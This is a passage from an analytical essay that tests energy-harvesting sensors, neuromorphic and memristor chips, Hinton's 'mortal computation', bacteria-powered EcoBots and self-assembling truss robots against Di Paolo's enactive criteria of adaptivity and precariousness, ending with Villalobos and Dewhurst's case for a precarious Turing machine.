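The first clause requires the device to distinguish tendencies. At 2.5 volts, the rule separates two possible futures, since transmitting would send the voltage towards about 1.5 volts, well below the cut-off, while sleeping would let it rise. AsTAR compares the voltage with the previous reading and responds differently depending on whether it is rising or falling. This is very nearly what the clause describes, and it answers the objection that the rule uses only the present level and not a trend.

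The second clause requires the device to change a tendency that is already taking it towards the limit. For example, a device running at 3 mW would fall from 2.5 volts to the cut-off in about a twentieth of a second. If it goes to sleep at, say, 2 volts, and there is still some light, its voltage starts to rise and it moves away from the limit. A device that only saves a checkpoint still crosses the limit. Not sending a message is a doubtful example, because the device only avoids a danger that it would have created itself.

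So the device meets both clauses, at least in how its voltage behaves. The definition also requires the limits to be those of the system's own viability. For Di Paolo, a system's organisation and current state define these limits, and an organism that moves outside them dies.

### Whose limit it is

The device's limit is extrinsic, because a designer chose the converter that cuts out at 1.8 volts. If an engineer replaced it with one that cuts out at 2.2 volts and forgot to update the program, the device would still operate as if the limit were 1.8 volts. It would send its message at 2.76 volts, as before, and fail partway through. Approximated prediction wouldn't solve this, because it learns how much energy tasks use but takes the cut-off voltage as given.

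Crossing the limit also does not destroy the device. The device loses time and volatile data in a power failure, but how much this matters depends on its job. The waste-bin sensor is designed to pass its cut-off after every report, whereas for a node that should measure the temperature every 30 seconds, the same event is a failure.

The device's priorities also don't serve the device. If it only had to stay on, it would do best never to transmit. Nasser and colleagues increased the penalty for inaction in one version of their network to stop it from going a long time without failures simply by staying idle. They also trained one version to transmit regularly and another to stay on, and the two behaved differently on the same simulated hardware. The difference came from the researchers' scoring, and nothing about the node made either behaviour better for it.

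A defender of the device could reply that organisms didn't choose their limits or priorities either. Natural selection shaped the temperature at which a person starts to shiver, just as an engineer chose the voltage at which the device goes to sleep. Organisms' priorities don't always serve their own survival. Pacific salmon, for example, die soon after they spawn. If limits and priorities that came from outside disqualify the device, they seem to disqualify the salmon too.

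This reply is right that a limit's outside origin can't rule the device out. But the point at which a system starts to respond differs from the limit it is responding to. Evolution shaped when people shiver, but a person who gets too cold dies because their heart and other organs stop working, and with them the processes that maintain the body. If evolution had set the shivering point wrongly, the cold would still kill. Evolution also influenced the lethal limit by shaping the organs, but that limit now depends on what the body needs to keep itself going.

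If chemists built a living cell from scratch and chose every gene in it, the cell would still fall apart once it could no longer maintain its membrane. Its limits would be its own in the sense that matters for adaptivity, even though people had designed it. Conversely, an engineer could let a computer breed thousands of simulated devices, keep the ones that worked best, and copy their voltage thresholds into a real one. No person would have chosen those thresholds, and they might well suit the device better than an engineer's guess, but the device could still spend a month below its cut-off voltage and start again when the light came back.

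## Neuromorphic sensors on harvested power

The devices described so far mostly run programs on ordinary microcontrollers, which draw 2 or 3 mW when active. Neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits imitate neurons, can do some recognition tasks on less than a tenth of that power. It also holds part of its state as electrical charge that drains away unless new signals replace it, so it seems a better candidate for precariousness than a stored program.

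### How a spiking neuron works

In the most common design, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, incoming spikes add charge to a small capacitor while the charge constantly leaks away. If the spikes arrive quickly enough, the capacitor's voltage reaches a threshold, the circuit sends out a spike, and the voltage resets.

Calle-Ortiz, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Spiking with Plasticity for Energy Aware Neuromorphic Systems*, use this model in a network that recognises activities such as walking from motion data. If a neuron has no built-in bias, its voltage *V* changes according to

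τ dV/dt = −V + I

where *I* is the input and *τ* sets how quickly the charge leaks. With a steady input, the voltage climbs from zero towards *I* and reaches the threshold *θ* after

t = τ ln(I / (I − θ))

In this network *τ* is 2 milliseconds. With a threshold of 1, an input of 1.5 produces a spike every 2.2 milliseconds. An input of 0.9 never produces one, however long it lasts, because the leak cancels it out before the voltage reaches 1. Some chips, such as the Xylo chip that Calle-Ortiz and colleagues used, are digital and don't need a physical capacitor for each neuron. They store the voltage as a number in memory and calculate the leak.

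A neuron without input uses almost no energy, and on some neuromorphic chips a spike takes less than 23 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Calle-Ortiz and colleagues reduced their network's power to about 120 microwatts. In office light that supplies 100 microwatts per square centimetre, the network would need a solar panel of at least 1.2 square centimetres, which is small enough for a wristband. But the power figure excludes any radio, and it also excludes the motion sensor because they fed recorded data into the chip. The waste bin's single LoRa message took 57.5 millijoules, enough to run this network for eight minutes. A device that recognises events by itself can use its radio only for those worth reporting.

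### Low power and harvested power

A sensor that uses little power cannot necessarily run on harvested power. In *EdgeSpike*, Lundström-Imanov and Yilmaz (2026) mention harvested energy as a possible supply, but the 64 spiking sensor nodes they tested for seven months on a railway viaduct had batteries. They projected a battery life of 1,978 days instead of 312. Calle-Ortiz and colleagues recommend their method for batteryless devices, but they also report its benefits in days of battery life.

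The label "self-powered" adds to the confusion. *Self‐Powered Neuromorphic Touch Sensors Based on Triboelectric Devices* (Torricelli and Pace, 2026) reviews sensors that generate a voltage when two materials touch and separate, as in static electricity. The sensor pad needs no power supply, but in most of the designs compared, its voltage only controls a transistor, whose current comes from a separate source at 1 millivolt to 90 volts.

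### A neural network wired to a solar cell

Jebali, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Powering AI at the edge*, ran a non-spiking neural network chip on harvested power. They connected it directly to a solar cell 5 millimetres square, with nothing to steady the voltage. The chip stores its weights, the numbers a network learns, in 32,768 memristors. A memristor is a resistor that keeps the resistance a strong enough voltage pulse has given it.

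Every weight and signal in this network is either +1 or −1. A neuron has 116 inputs. The circuit counts how many agree with their weights, and the neuron outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether the count is above or below a threshold. Each weight takes two memristors, one with low resistance and one with high, and the circuit reads the weight by checking which is lower. A drop in the supply voltage affects both memristors equally, so the comparison is usually still correct.

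The circuit can often misread a weight without changing its output. If the threshold is 58 and 70 inputs agree, a few misreadings don't matter, but if only 59 agree, two misreadings can reverse the output. In tests on a laboratory supply, the researchers found no errors when the number of agreeing inputs was more than five away from the threshold.

They then lit the solar cell with a halogen lamp at several intensities, measured in suns (one sun is 100 mW per square centimetre). At 8 suns, the chip did almost as well as on the laboratory supply. At 0.08 suns, it still worked but made more errors. To see how these errors would matter in practice, the researchers simulated two larger networks with the measured error rates, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

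| Light | Digits correct | Photographs correct |
|---|---|---|
| No circuit errors | 97.2% | 86.6% |
| 8 suns | 97.1% | 83.6% |
| 0.8 suns | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| 0.36 suns | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| 0.08 suns | 96.5% | 73.4% |

Accuracy drops more on the photographs because the differences between their classes are subtler, so more counts fall close to the threshold. Most of the images that the network starts to misclassify in dim light are unusual.

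This is good evidence that the chip tolerates a poor supply, but the setup was not a self-powered image sensor, because a separate microcontroller, connected to a computer, supplied the inputs and collected the outputs. The solar cell's design suits indoor light, but 0.08 suns is 8 mW per square centimetre, about eighty times the office-light figure.

Jebali and colleagues' chip consumes less as its supply weakens, because the energy per calculation is proportional to the square of the voltage. A calculation at 0.7 volts uses about a third of the energy it uses at 1.2 volts. They call the chip's behaviour in dim light "self-adaptive", but a torch with a failing battery also dims and uses less power. The circuit isn't adaptive in Di Paolo's sense, because it can't detect that the light is fading.

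### Sensors powered by what they sense

Torricelli and Pace describe a touch sensor by Han and colleagues that gets all its energy from the touch. Pressing a pad 4 centimetres square charges a small capacitor. At a certain voltage, a transistor suddenly starts to conduct and the capacitor discharges, producing a spike. One press can produce several spikes, and a firmer press produces more. Each spike takes 0.98 nanojoules. *Memristor-Based Spiking Neuromorphic Systems Toward Brain-Inspired Perception and Computing* describes a similar design, in which a memristor circuit turns pressure on piezoelectric sensors into spikes.

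In a follow-up to Han's sensor, Lee and colleagues connected four pads, each the size of a pen tip, to four of these neurons and recognised gestures with 92.5% accuracy. The spiking network that did the recognising learned from recorded signals, so the result doesn't show that touch could power the recognition as well. (Torricelli and Pace call this system "self-aware", but they only mean that it is active when somebody touches it.)

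In such sensors, the signal also supplies the power, so a weak signal means a weak supply. A light touch produces few spikes and a very light one produces none, and both are accurate readings rather than failures.

Another touch sensor in the review imitates pain. It stays off at a force of 1 newton and fires above about 1.5 newtons. In an animal, pain warns of damage to its own body. The designer can change this sensor's threshold by changing the size of the pad, whether or not that force would harm the sensor, so the threshold is extrinsic.

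Light can also be both the signal and the power supply. Komatsu, Hosoda and Ikuno (2025), in *Polarity-tunable dye-sensitized optoelectronic artificial synapses for physical reservoir computing-based machine vision*, joined two small solar cells with different dyes so that blue light produces a positive voltage and red light a negative one. The voltage takes time to rise and fall, so it depends on recent light as well as present light, and in the dark it decays to zero. The researchers filmed members of their team bending, waving, jumping and running, cut each video into eight strips, and used coloured LEDs to expose the device to the changing brightness of each strip. From the eight resulting voltages, the system identified both the colour and the movement 82% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. It never got the colour wrong. An ordinary neural network on a computer made the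 final decision, so only the sensing was self-powered.

Kumar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Symbiosis of Solar Cell and Memristor*, connected a toy solar panel to a memristor that doesn't hold its state for long. Bright light pushes the voltage past a threshold, and the memristor's resistance falls. The memristor then draws more current, which pulls the panel's voltage down. When the light goes away, the resistance drifts back up. Kumar and colleagues hope such a pairing could imitate the way the brain reduces its activity when energy is scarce. So far they have shown only the switching, not a recognition task.

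The panel and the memristor affect each other, but neither needs the other to work, so they lack the operational closure that the word "symbiosis" suggests. The panel produces a voltage in the light with or without the memristor, and the memristor switches just as well on a laboratory supply.

### Fewer spikes when energy is short

Calle-Ortiz and colleagues propose responding to a weak supply more deliberately, by raising the threshold. Spikes use energy, and a higher threshold makes them less frequent. In the example with an input of 1.5, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.4 lengthens the gap between spikes from 2.2 to 5.4 milliseconds.

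Raising the firing threshold of an ordinary spiking network can sharply reduce its accuracy. On one set of motion data, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 20.2% when the threshold rose from 1 to 1.4. The new method, ASPEN, picks a random threshold for each batch of training examples, so the network learns to work with many. One version, trained with thresholds between 1 and 2, was still 83.7% accurate at a threshold of 1.6 and used 4,776 spikes per sample, compared with 16,017 for the ordinary network. On the Xylo chip, the method cut power from about 250 to 120 microwatts with no loss of accuracy.

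In a finished device, an energy monitor would choose the threshold *θ* that maximizes accuracy, *A(θ)*, while keeping the number of spikes, *S(θ)*, at or below *E*, the number the device has enough energy for. In the experiments, the researchers set the thresholds themselves, in steps from 0.6 to 2.4. They neither measured nor simulated a harvested supply, so the link between available energy and spiking remains an untested design.

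The theory behind the method also looks weaker than the results. Calle-Ortiz and colleagues argue from Jensen's inequality that random thresholds should reduce spiking on average. That requires the probability of a spike to be a concave function of the threshold (one whose graph curves downwards). If the neurons' voltages are normally distributed, this holds only for thresholds below the average voltage, where a neuron would be over its threshold more than half the time. In a network that saves energy by spiking rarely, the thresholds would be above the average voltage. Some networks trained with random thresholds used nearly three times as many spikes as the ordinary one when both ran at a threshold of 1. The savings came from being able to raise the threshold afterwards.

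Fluctuating supplies do feature in the training method of Mishra, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting DNN Training for Intermittently-Powered Energy-Harvesting Micro-Computers*, which is for conventional networks without spikes. At each training step, they take an energy level *E* from a trace of a harvester's output and switch off a share of the neurons:

d = d_max (1 − E / E_max)

If *d_max* is 0.5 and energy is at a fifth of its peak, 40% of the neurons are off. The network also calculates with fewer digits when energy is low. Mishra and colleagues report accuracy 6% to 22% better than earlier methods. Using the same traces to set the thresholds in a spiking network would be a fairer test of whether ASPEN suits batteryless devices.

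### What is left after a power failure

When Jebali and colleagues' chip loses power, it loses the calculation in progress but keeps its weights. Memristors of this type can hold their state for ten years. Once the light returns, the chip can begin a new calculation immediately or repeat the one that failed.

However, its solar cell could not have powered the writing of those weights. Setting the memristors takes up to 4.5 volts, and the cell supplies 1.23 volts even at 8 suns. The researchers trained the network on a computer and wrote the weights beforehand using a laboratory supply.

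Other artificial synapses hold their state for much less time. *Light-tunable charge dynamics enable ultralow-power bidirectional lead-free perovskite synapses for intelligent vision* describes one that uses about a femtojoule (a millionth of a nanojoule) per event. Light of one colour strengthens the synapse and light of another weakens it. The strengthening lasts 350 seconds and the weakening more than 8,000, so the synapse could lose much of its stored state during a night in the dark. In a touch sensor described in *Triboelectric Wearable Sensors for Human-Centric Smart Electronics*, electrons trapped in the material store the memory. The same press produces 0.3 volts at first and about 5 volts after about 42 repetitions.

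The charge on the neurons disappears fastest, but losing it matters less because it would soon have leaked away anyway. With a leak time constant of 2 milliseconds, less than 1% remains after 10 milliseconds without input, whether the power is on or off. The slowest signals in Calle-Ortiz and colleagues' network have a time constant of 256 milliseconds, so about 2% is left after a second. A one-second power failure therefore erases little that the network would have kept through a second of stillness, though the network misses whatever happens during the failure. Because a spiking neuron's intermediate results are supposed to fade, they don't need the checkpoints that a conventional program uses to preserve its own.

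### Whether a leaking charge is precarious

A charge that drains away unless it is constantly renewed sounds like the sort of process Di Paolo had in mind. Suppose an engineer connects three spiking neurons in a ring so that each excites the next, and one spike from outside sets spikes circulating. If the engineer then cuts one connection but leaves the power on, the remaining charge leaks away within milliseconds and the spiking stops. Like the converter and processor that keep each other running, the ring has operational closure and meets a literal reading of the precariousness condition.

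The ring is a physical version of the self-exciting network that Di Paolo used to show that closure is not enough. Charge leaks through a component that works the same way whether the network is active or silent, and the capacitors and threshold circuits don't depend on the spikes either. This weakens the argument a defender could make that the physical leak makes the ring a stronger case than a simulation. If the engineer repairs the connection a month later and sends in one spike, the ring starts up again as before, so only the pattern of activity was at risk.

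Ordinary computer memory is another reason to doubt that leaking charge is enough for precariousness. A laptop's main memory stores each of its billions of bits as charge on a leaky capacitor, and the laptop itself has to rewrite them many times a second or the data is lost. If this counted as precariousness, enactive philosophers could hardly use ordinary computers as their example of machines without it.

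The spiking systems that have come closest to running on harvested power lack closure. In Calle-Ortiz and colleagues' network, spikes pass from the input through three layers to the output and never return.

### Computations that die with their hardware

In 2022, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that what some machines learn might be mortal. Ordinary software is "immortal" in his sense because people can run the same program or weights on another machine. In a mortal computation, the learned values work only on the hardware that learned them, so "it dies with the hardware" (Hinton, quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*).

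Suppose a task needs a connection of strength 1.2. On one chip, the component for that connection passes 20% more current than it should, so training arrives at a setting of 1.0. On a second chip, the same component passes 20% less current than it should. If an engineer copies the setting to the second chip, the connection has a strength of 0.8, and the chip performs the task incorrectly. With thousands of such differences, the copied settings may be useless.

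Engineers might accept this because it can save energy. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, point out that moving data between a processor and separate memory chips can take nearly 100 times as much power as calculating with it. Hardware that computes inside its memory avoids that transfer, and it can be cheaper to make if its parts don't have to be identical. *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (2023) adds that neuromorphic computers often use randomness and continuously varying quantities, so their designers can't separate hardware from software as neatly as in a digital computer.

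Jebali and colleagues' chip is immortal by this standard. It uses paired memristors to keep small differences between components from affecting the result, and the same weights should work on another copy of the chip. Its errors are more specific to each copy, because they probably come from particular memristors that were poorly programmed. If someone retrained the network to work around one chip's bad memristors, the new weights would suit that chip better than any other, and the computation would become partly mortal.

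The strength of the idea depends on why copying fails. Kleiner distinguishes two readings, one in which the computation is ordinary but not fully known to an outside programmer, and one in which it goes beyond what ordinary computation allows. On the first reading, someone who measured every component could work out the right settings for a second chip, so the function is hard but not impossible to copy. The example of the connection strengths depends only on the first reading.

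Ororbia and Friston compare the loss of a mortal computation to the loss of an organism's knowledge when the organism can no longer maintain itself. They hold that intelligent behaviour is bound up with persisting in a world that could end it, so their mortal computer would also regulate and maintain itself. That may be a good thing to build, but self-maintenance doesn't follow from the fact that nobody can copy the machine's function. The sound of a particular violin depends on its wood and is lost if the violin burns, yet the violin does nothing to keep itself from burning. A chip with uncopyable weights would lose them if somebody crushed it, but if it held them in memristors like those in Jebali and colleagues' chip, it would not have to do anything to keep them.

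Two boards can both continue a run from the same checkpoint, which is a difficulty for precarious machines. Mortal computation helps because this problem doesn't arise if only one chip can perform a learned function.

Something that can be copied can still need to sustain itself. A bacterium copies itself whenever it divides, and each of the two resulting cells still has to take in food and replace its worn-out proteins.

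## Robots that gather their own energy and materials

A batteryless sensor can ration its energy but has to wait for more, whereas a mobile robot can go and find some. Grey Walter's robot tortoises were among the first machines to do so. They steered by light and normally turned away from a very bright lamp. The roboticist Owen Holland, quoted in *Models of robotic feeding, choice, and the survival mechanism* (Tucker, 2014), says that as the batteries ran down, the amplifier in the tortoise's circuit became weaker, which made it harder for the tortoise to turn away. Walter had put a bright lamp in the hutch that housed the charger, so a tortoise with a full battery avoided the hutch and one with a low battery drove in.

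The tortoise's fading battery changed its steering directly, without any part that measured the battery. Dim light similarly reduces the energy use of Jebali and colleagues' chip, but the tortoise's new behaviour led it to more energy. This makes the tortoise a better candidate for adaptivity than a node that can only postpone its radio messages. The method may not have been very reliable, since Holland calls it a "claimed ability". Even when it worked, recharging kept the tortoise moving but did not maintain its wheels or wiring, so in Boden's terms the tortoise had its own packet of energy but did not produce itself.

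Tucker proposes a robot that would look for a charging station or a wireless power signal, and learn from experience which to try first. If it failed to recharge in time, it would switch off, and with volatile memory it would also lose everything it had learned. Tucker suggests that such a machine could come to realise that it controls its own life and death. But a designer could remove most of the danger by fitting non-volatile memory, and the robot's body would survive either way.

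### Robots that run on bacteria

People supplied the electricity for the tortoises' charger. Researchers in Bristol wanted a robot that could find food outdoors, and in 2000 they built a prototype that hunted slugs. According to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, it could find and catch them, but its methane fuel cell would never have produced enough energy to keep it running. The researchers then built the EcoBots, which use microbial fuel cells, in which living bacteria turn food into electricity.

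Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman, in *Energetically Autonomous Robots*, call a robot energetically autonomous if it can stay in a viable state for long periods without crossing any of its "lethal limits", for instance by running up an energy debt from which it can't recover. They want robots to achieve this "without the burden of self-reproduction". Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2009), in *Artificial symbiosis in EcoBots*, accept that solar-powered robots such as NASA's Mars rover Spirit already meet the definition. They use food instead because some places where robots might work, such as sewers, have no sunlight.

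A microbial fuel cell like those in the first EcoBot has two chambers separated by a membrane. In one chamber, bacteria break down sugar, which releases electrons. A chemical called a mediator enters the bacteria, picks up some of these electrons and carries them to an electrode. The electrons then flow through the robot's circuits to an electrode in the other chamber, where another chemical accepts them. Hydrogen ions cross the membrane and balance the charge.

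*Artificial Metabolism*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman, describes EcoBot I (2003) as the first robot powered directly and entirely by bacteria. It is a disc 22 centimetres across and weighs 960 grams. Eight fuel cells containing *E. coli* and a sugar solution charge six capacitors. When the stored energy reaches an upper threshold, a circuit releases it to two motors, and two light sensors steer the robot towards a lamp. When the energy falls to a lower threshold, the motors stop until the capacitors have recharged. The researchers ran seven trials, filming two and recording data from the other five.

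They call these bursts of movement "pulsed behaviour", but the cycle is the same as a batteryless sensor's, and so is the cause. A fuel cell of this type produces about 0.7 volts with nothing connected, so through the 10,000-ohm resistor that the researchers used in bench tests it can deliver at most

0.7² / 10,000 = 0.000049 watts, or 49 microwatts

Eight such cells would together provide less than 0.4 mW, far too little to drive the motors continuously.

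The reported efficiency was 1.56%, and the energy output was about 37 joules. If both figures describe the same run, the sugar contained about 2,400 joules, roughly the energy in 0.15 grams of glucose. The output would have powered about 600 of the waste bin's reports. Nobody refreshed the bacteria's food during a run, and acid waste built up in the cells. The mediator also broke down after three or four weeks, so somebody had to replace it. In later bench tests, Ieropoulos and colleagues added salt and an amino acid, reduced the sugar, and got the same power for ten days instead of one.

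EcoBot-II needed no mediator. It used bacteria from sewage sludge, took oxygen from the air and could run on dead flies (Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, 2005, *EcoBot-II*). It could move, sense, process information and communicate, but according to the review *Microbial fuel cells*, people still had to feed the first two EcoBots.

*EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot of the same name that collected food and water, digested the food in an artificial gut and expelled the waste. The robot captured only about 1% of the food's chemical energy, according to Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010). It ran on sludge for seven days, until it had a mechanical failure that it couldn't repair and somebody had to intervene.

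### The cost of a meal

The earlier EcoBots worked in controlled surroundings and fed from purpose-built dispensers. *Towards Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots* (Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2016) describes a floating robot designed to take its food from the water around it. It has a soft folding mouth and a single fuel cell as its stomach. In the planned cycle, the robot charges to an upper threshold, opens its mouth, moves through the water, closes its mouth, and uses any surplus energy for other work. When its charge falls to a lower threshold, it stops and digests.

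For this to continue, the electrical energy harvested from a meal has to exceed the electrical energy that the body uses:

E_harvested > E_body

Opening and closing the mouth takes only 0.2 joules of mechanical work, but the first motor the researchers tested used 1.4 joules to open it and 4.19 to close it, wasting more than 96% of the electricity. Earlier fuel cells of a similar type had produced about 5 joules per meal, so the robot would have lost about 0.6 joules on each meal, even before it used any energy to swim.

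Philamore and colleagues then tried more efficient motors and concluded that the design has the potential for energy autonomy. They tested the motors in a copy of the robot without microbes. It ran on capacitors charged with 2.64 joules, the average they had harvested from the real stomach, and a person operated the switches. *Neural Networks Predicting Microbial Fuel Cells Output for Soft Robotics Applications* describes a later robot, the Row-bot, which swims, feeds its one stomach through a soft mouth, and has no other source of power. The voltage on its capacitor determines when it swims and feeds.

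### A simulated robot with two needs

A microbial fuel cell can need water as well as food, so a robot may have to choose between them. *Microbial fuel cell driven behavioral dynamics in robot simulations* (Montebelli, Lowe and colleagues, 2010) describes a simulated robot that had to keep enough water at one electrode and enough food at the other. The study used a genetic algorithm instead of hand-written rules for when to seek each. The algorithm tries many controllers, keeps the most successful and varies them. In the evolved robots, water and food levels influenced what the robot did next. Some strategies kept the robot active continuously, while others worked in pulses, as EcoBot I did.

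Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues (2010), in *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy*, gave a similar robot a two-resource problem, a standard test in which an agent must keep obtaining two things it needs. They found two successful strategies and identified "motivation-like states" in both. The term refers to repeating patterns in the robot's dynamics and doesn't imply that the robot felt hungry. The robot also evolved a simple form of anticipation, which *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* describes as turning and tilting its camera.

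When Lowe and colleagues altered the simulated metabolism after the robot had evolved, its anticipation became less effective, even when the change made the metabolism much less restrictive. They take this as support for the view that a robot's motivation has to be grounded in its energy needs if the robot is to be adaptive and capable of cognition.

A simpler explanation is that the algorithm fitted the controller to one set of conditions. Such controllers often do worse when conditions change, even if the task gets easier, just as a robot that evolved to walk on carpet might well stumble on a smoother floor. Worse performance without a metabolism therefore wouldn't show that cognition requires one. A better test would compare robots that evolved with a metabolism against robots that evolved for the same task without one. The simulated robot's energy was also only a number, like that of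 the animals in *Creatures*, so running out of it did not affect the computer.

### What the bacteria contribute

The physical EcoBots are harder to dismiss, because each one contains living bacteria, which can die. Ieropoulos and Melhuish (2018), in *Energy and metabolism*, call them symbiotic robots. The machine stops working if the bacteria stop producing energy, and it feeds the bacteria and removes their waste. The two seem to depend on each other, as operational closure requires.

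Suppose an engineer moves the bacteria to a warm flask with plenty of food and connects the robot's circuits to a laboratory power supply. The bacteria stay alive and the motors keep turning. But the engineer has replaced part of the organisation, the feeding mechanism, just as with the solar node's converter. If the engineer also stops feeding the bacteria, they starve, and the loop between bacteria and machine meets the precariousness condition, read literally.

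But the converter and processor that keep each other running also satisfy that reading. The EcoBot adds bacteria, which do fall apart without food, but they were already precarious in the sewage works. The robot's frame, motors and circuits survive the death of the bacteria, and a fresh batch of sludge can start the robot again.

Ieropoulos and colleagues describe a type of fuel cell that ties the bacteria more closely to the machine. It uses *Geobacter sulfurreducens*, which forms a layer on the electrode and releases electrons directly into it. The electrode accepts these electrons as oxygen does in human respiration. The current that powers the robot is therefore part of how the bacteria stay alive, and if the circuit were disconnected, the bacteria would need somewhere else to release their electrons. They depend on the circuit for respiration as well as food, but the circuit would still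 exist without them.

In another type, the bacteria depend on one another. *Desulfovibrio desulfuricans* produces a natural mediator, but it needs lactate and an oxygen-free environment. Two other species make the lactate and use up the oxygen, and two more consume the acetate that would otherwise build up as waste. This community is closer to a self-sustaining network than anything in the robot's electronics.

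The robot's reliance on another organism's metabolism is not enough reason to disqualify it, since the mitochondria in human cells also descend from free-living bacteria. However, a cell makes most of the proteins in its mitochondria and uses the energy the mitochondria provide to build and repair itself. An EcoBot uses the energy from its bacteria to move, sense and, in the case of EcoBot-III, handle food, but not to make new parts such as motors or membranes.

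Some robots spend energy protecting their hardware. The Spirit rover used part of its electricity to keep its electronics warm during the Martian winter. NASA lost contact with it in 2010, when it was stuck in sand and short of sunlight, and engineers thought the cold had probably damaged it. A long power failure was therefore much more dangerous for Spirit than for a batteryless node in a drawer. Heaters can prevent damage, but to recover from it, a robot needs to repair or replace its parts.

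### Robots that absorb parts

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025), in *Robot metabolism*, published in *Science Advances*, built robots that can add and replace parts. They use the term "robot metabolism" for a process that meets two conditions:

1. The robot grows using only its own abilities, with no physical help except from other robots made of the same components.
2. The only things it receives from outside are energy and material, and the material consists of robots or robot parts.

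The robots consist of Truss Links, motorised bars that can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres and have a magnet at each end. Each link weighs 280 grams, contains its own processor and batteries, and can crawl forwards and backwards by itself.

In the main experiment, six links started at the top of a sloping, carpeted course. Three joined to form a triangle and three to form a star, and the triangle then attached to the star. The combined robot crawled off a ledge and used an obstacle to fold itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Further down, the tetrahedron picked up a seventh link, which the researchers had laid out beforehand, and used it as a walking stick. The extra link made it about two-thirds faster on a 10-degree slope.

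A person controlled the links from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. The researchers adjusted the course over 37 attempts to form a tetrahedron, and after the last adjustment the operator succeeded on the sixth try. A finished robot could also help another form by reaching through a slot and lifting a flat arrangement of links into a tetrahedron. This worked in three of ten attempts once the researchers had settled on a setup.

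Wyder and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each in which six links moved at random. The links formed the flat shape that comes before the tetrahedron in 44.3% of the runs, but never formed the tetrahedron. Wyder and colleagues nevertheless infer that links could "grow" by moving randomly if they had enough time. They may be right, but with no successes in 2,000 runs, the chance of forming a tetrahedron in one run is probably below about 3/2,000, or 0.15%, and could be much lower, so for now the growth also depends on the operator.

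The robots recovered from two kinds of damage. In one test, they crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge and came apart at the magnets. Some reassembled, but other attempts failed, sometimes because links rolled away. The researchers chose a low drop so that the links themselves wouldn't break.

The other test involved a "dead" link, meaning one whose battery had run low. Truss Links are programmed to contract and detach when this happens, which Wyder and colleagues compare to programmed cell death in animals. The tetrahedron first attached itself to a spare link. The operator then triggered the dead link to detach, and it rolled down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled twice to move the spare into position, and was using it to walk just over six minutes after the test began.

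Unlike a batteryless sensor, this robot can break up when it runs short of energy. If every battery ran low, all the links would detach, leaving a pile of separate bars. This apparent limit on the robot's existence arises because its designers programmed the links to detach. The magnets are permanent and need no power to hold the links together, so a different program would leave the robot standing with flat batteries. A discarded link isn't destroyed either, since somebody could recharge it and use it again.

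### What the robot makes and what people supply

The truss robot can arrange its own links but can't make them. The researchers built each link from more than $200 of materials, including bought motors and 3D-printed shells. Connectors and motor shafts sometimes worked loose with use, and no robot in the experiments could tighten them. Absorbing a link doesn't provide power to the rest of the robot, because the links can't share power through their connectors. An animal, by contrast, can use one meal both to build its body and to power any part of it.

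Wyder and colleagues defend the use of standard parts by pointing out that living things build an enormous variety of proteins from about 20 amino acids. The human body can't make nine of these and has to get them from food. Since the body relies on ready-made ingredients, it isn't obvious why using ready-made links should count against a robot.

The answer depends on what the ingredients can do before they are taken in. A Truss Link is a working robot before it joins anything, so most of what makes the larger robot function was already present in the links. Most of what makes a muscle function comes from how the body assembles its proteins, because an amino acid can't do the work of an enzyme or a muscle fibre until a cell has joined it to many others in the right order.

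*Self-Concern Across Scales* also distinguishes self-production from self-replication, in which a robot uses materials supplied to it to build copies of itself. A robot might build a copy every month and still wear out because it never replaced its own bearings.

*Enacting Plant-Inspired Robotics* quotes an even stricter standard from Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno, who hold that a system with basic autonomy must regenerate all the constraints that define it, including part of its own boundary. A truss robot that reattaches a fallen link restores one of these constraints, the shape that allows it to walk. In this respect it resembles Nave's water-powered digger, which maintains its channel but not its wheel.

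Growing robots imitate plants by extending their bodies at the tip. *Toward Growing Robots* treats them as a separate category from modular robots that assemble themselves. Some carry a small 3D printer at the tip, which melts plastic filament and deposits it as a new section of the body, so the robot makes the section itself instead of attaching a finished one. But people supply the filament, and the printer can't make another printer or replace its own motor.

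*How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* describes a project to develop a machine that would copy itself on the Moon, extracting both its materials and its energy from local resources. The paper compares the role of 3D printing, which would be central to the process, to that of the ribosome. Waste from one process would become raw material for another.

If such a machine also used its printer to replace its own worn parts, it would have most of what the truss robot lacks. The hardest part to replace might be the printer itself. The lunar machine would have to print the parts of a new printer before the old one failed and have a way to assemble them, much as a cell's ribosomes help to make their own replacements.

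## Whether a machine could be made precarious, and what would follow for consciousness

None of the devices and robots described so far was designed to be precarious in Di Paolo's sense. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that a precarious machine could be built, and that it could even be a Turing machine, the simple device Alan Turing used in 1936 to define computation. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading one symbol at each step. Fixed rules determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which internal state comes next. Enactive philosophers usually contrast such machines with living things, because a user supplies the input and collects the output.

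### A Turing machine that finds its own fuel

Villalobos and Dewhurst consider three properties that enactivists require of an autonomous system: closure, self-determination and precariousness.

They introduce closure with a thermostat. If the temperature sensor is in one house and the radiator in another, the sensor affects the radiator but the radiator has no effect on the sensor. If both are in the same house, the radiator warms the air, the air warms the sensor, and the sensor switches the radiator off, so the air completes the circuit. A Turing machine's tape can play the same role, because what the head writes affects what it reads later. A machine that read one tape and wrote on another would be open, like the split thermostat.

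Self-determination means that a system's own structure determines how it responds to events. A 0 on the tape triggers a response, but the machine's rules determine what that response is, and a machine with different rules could respond differently to the same 0.

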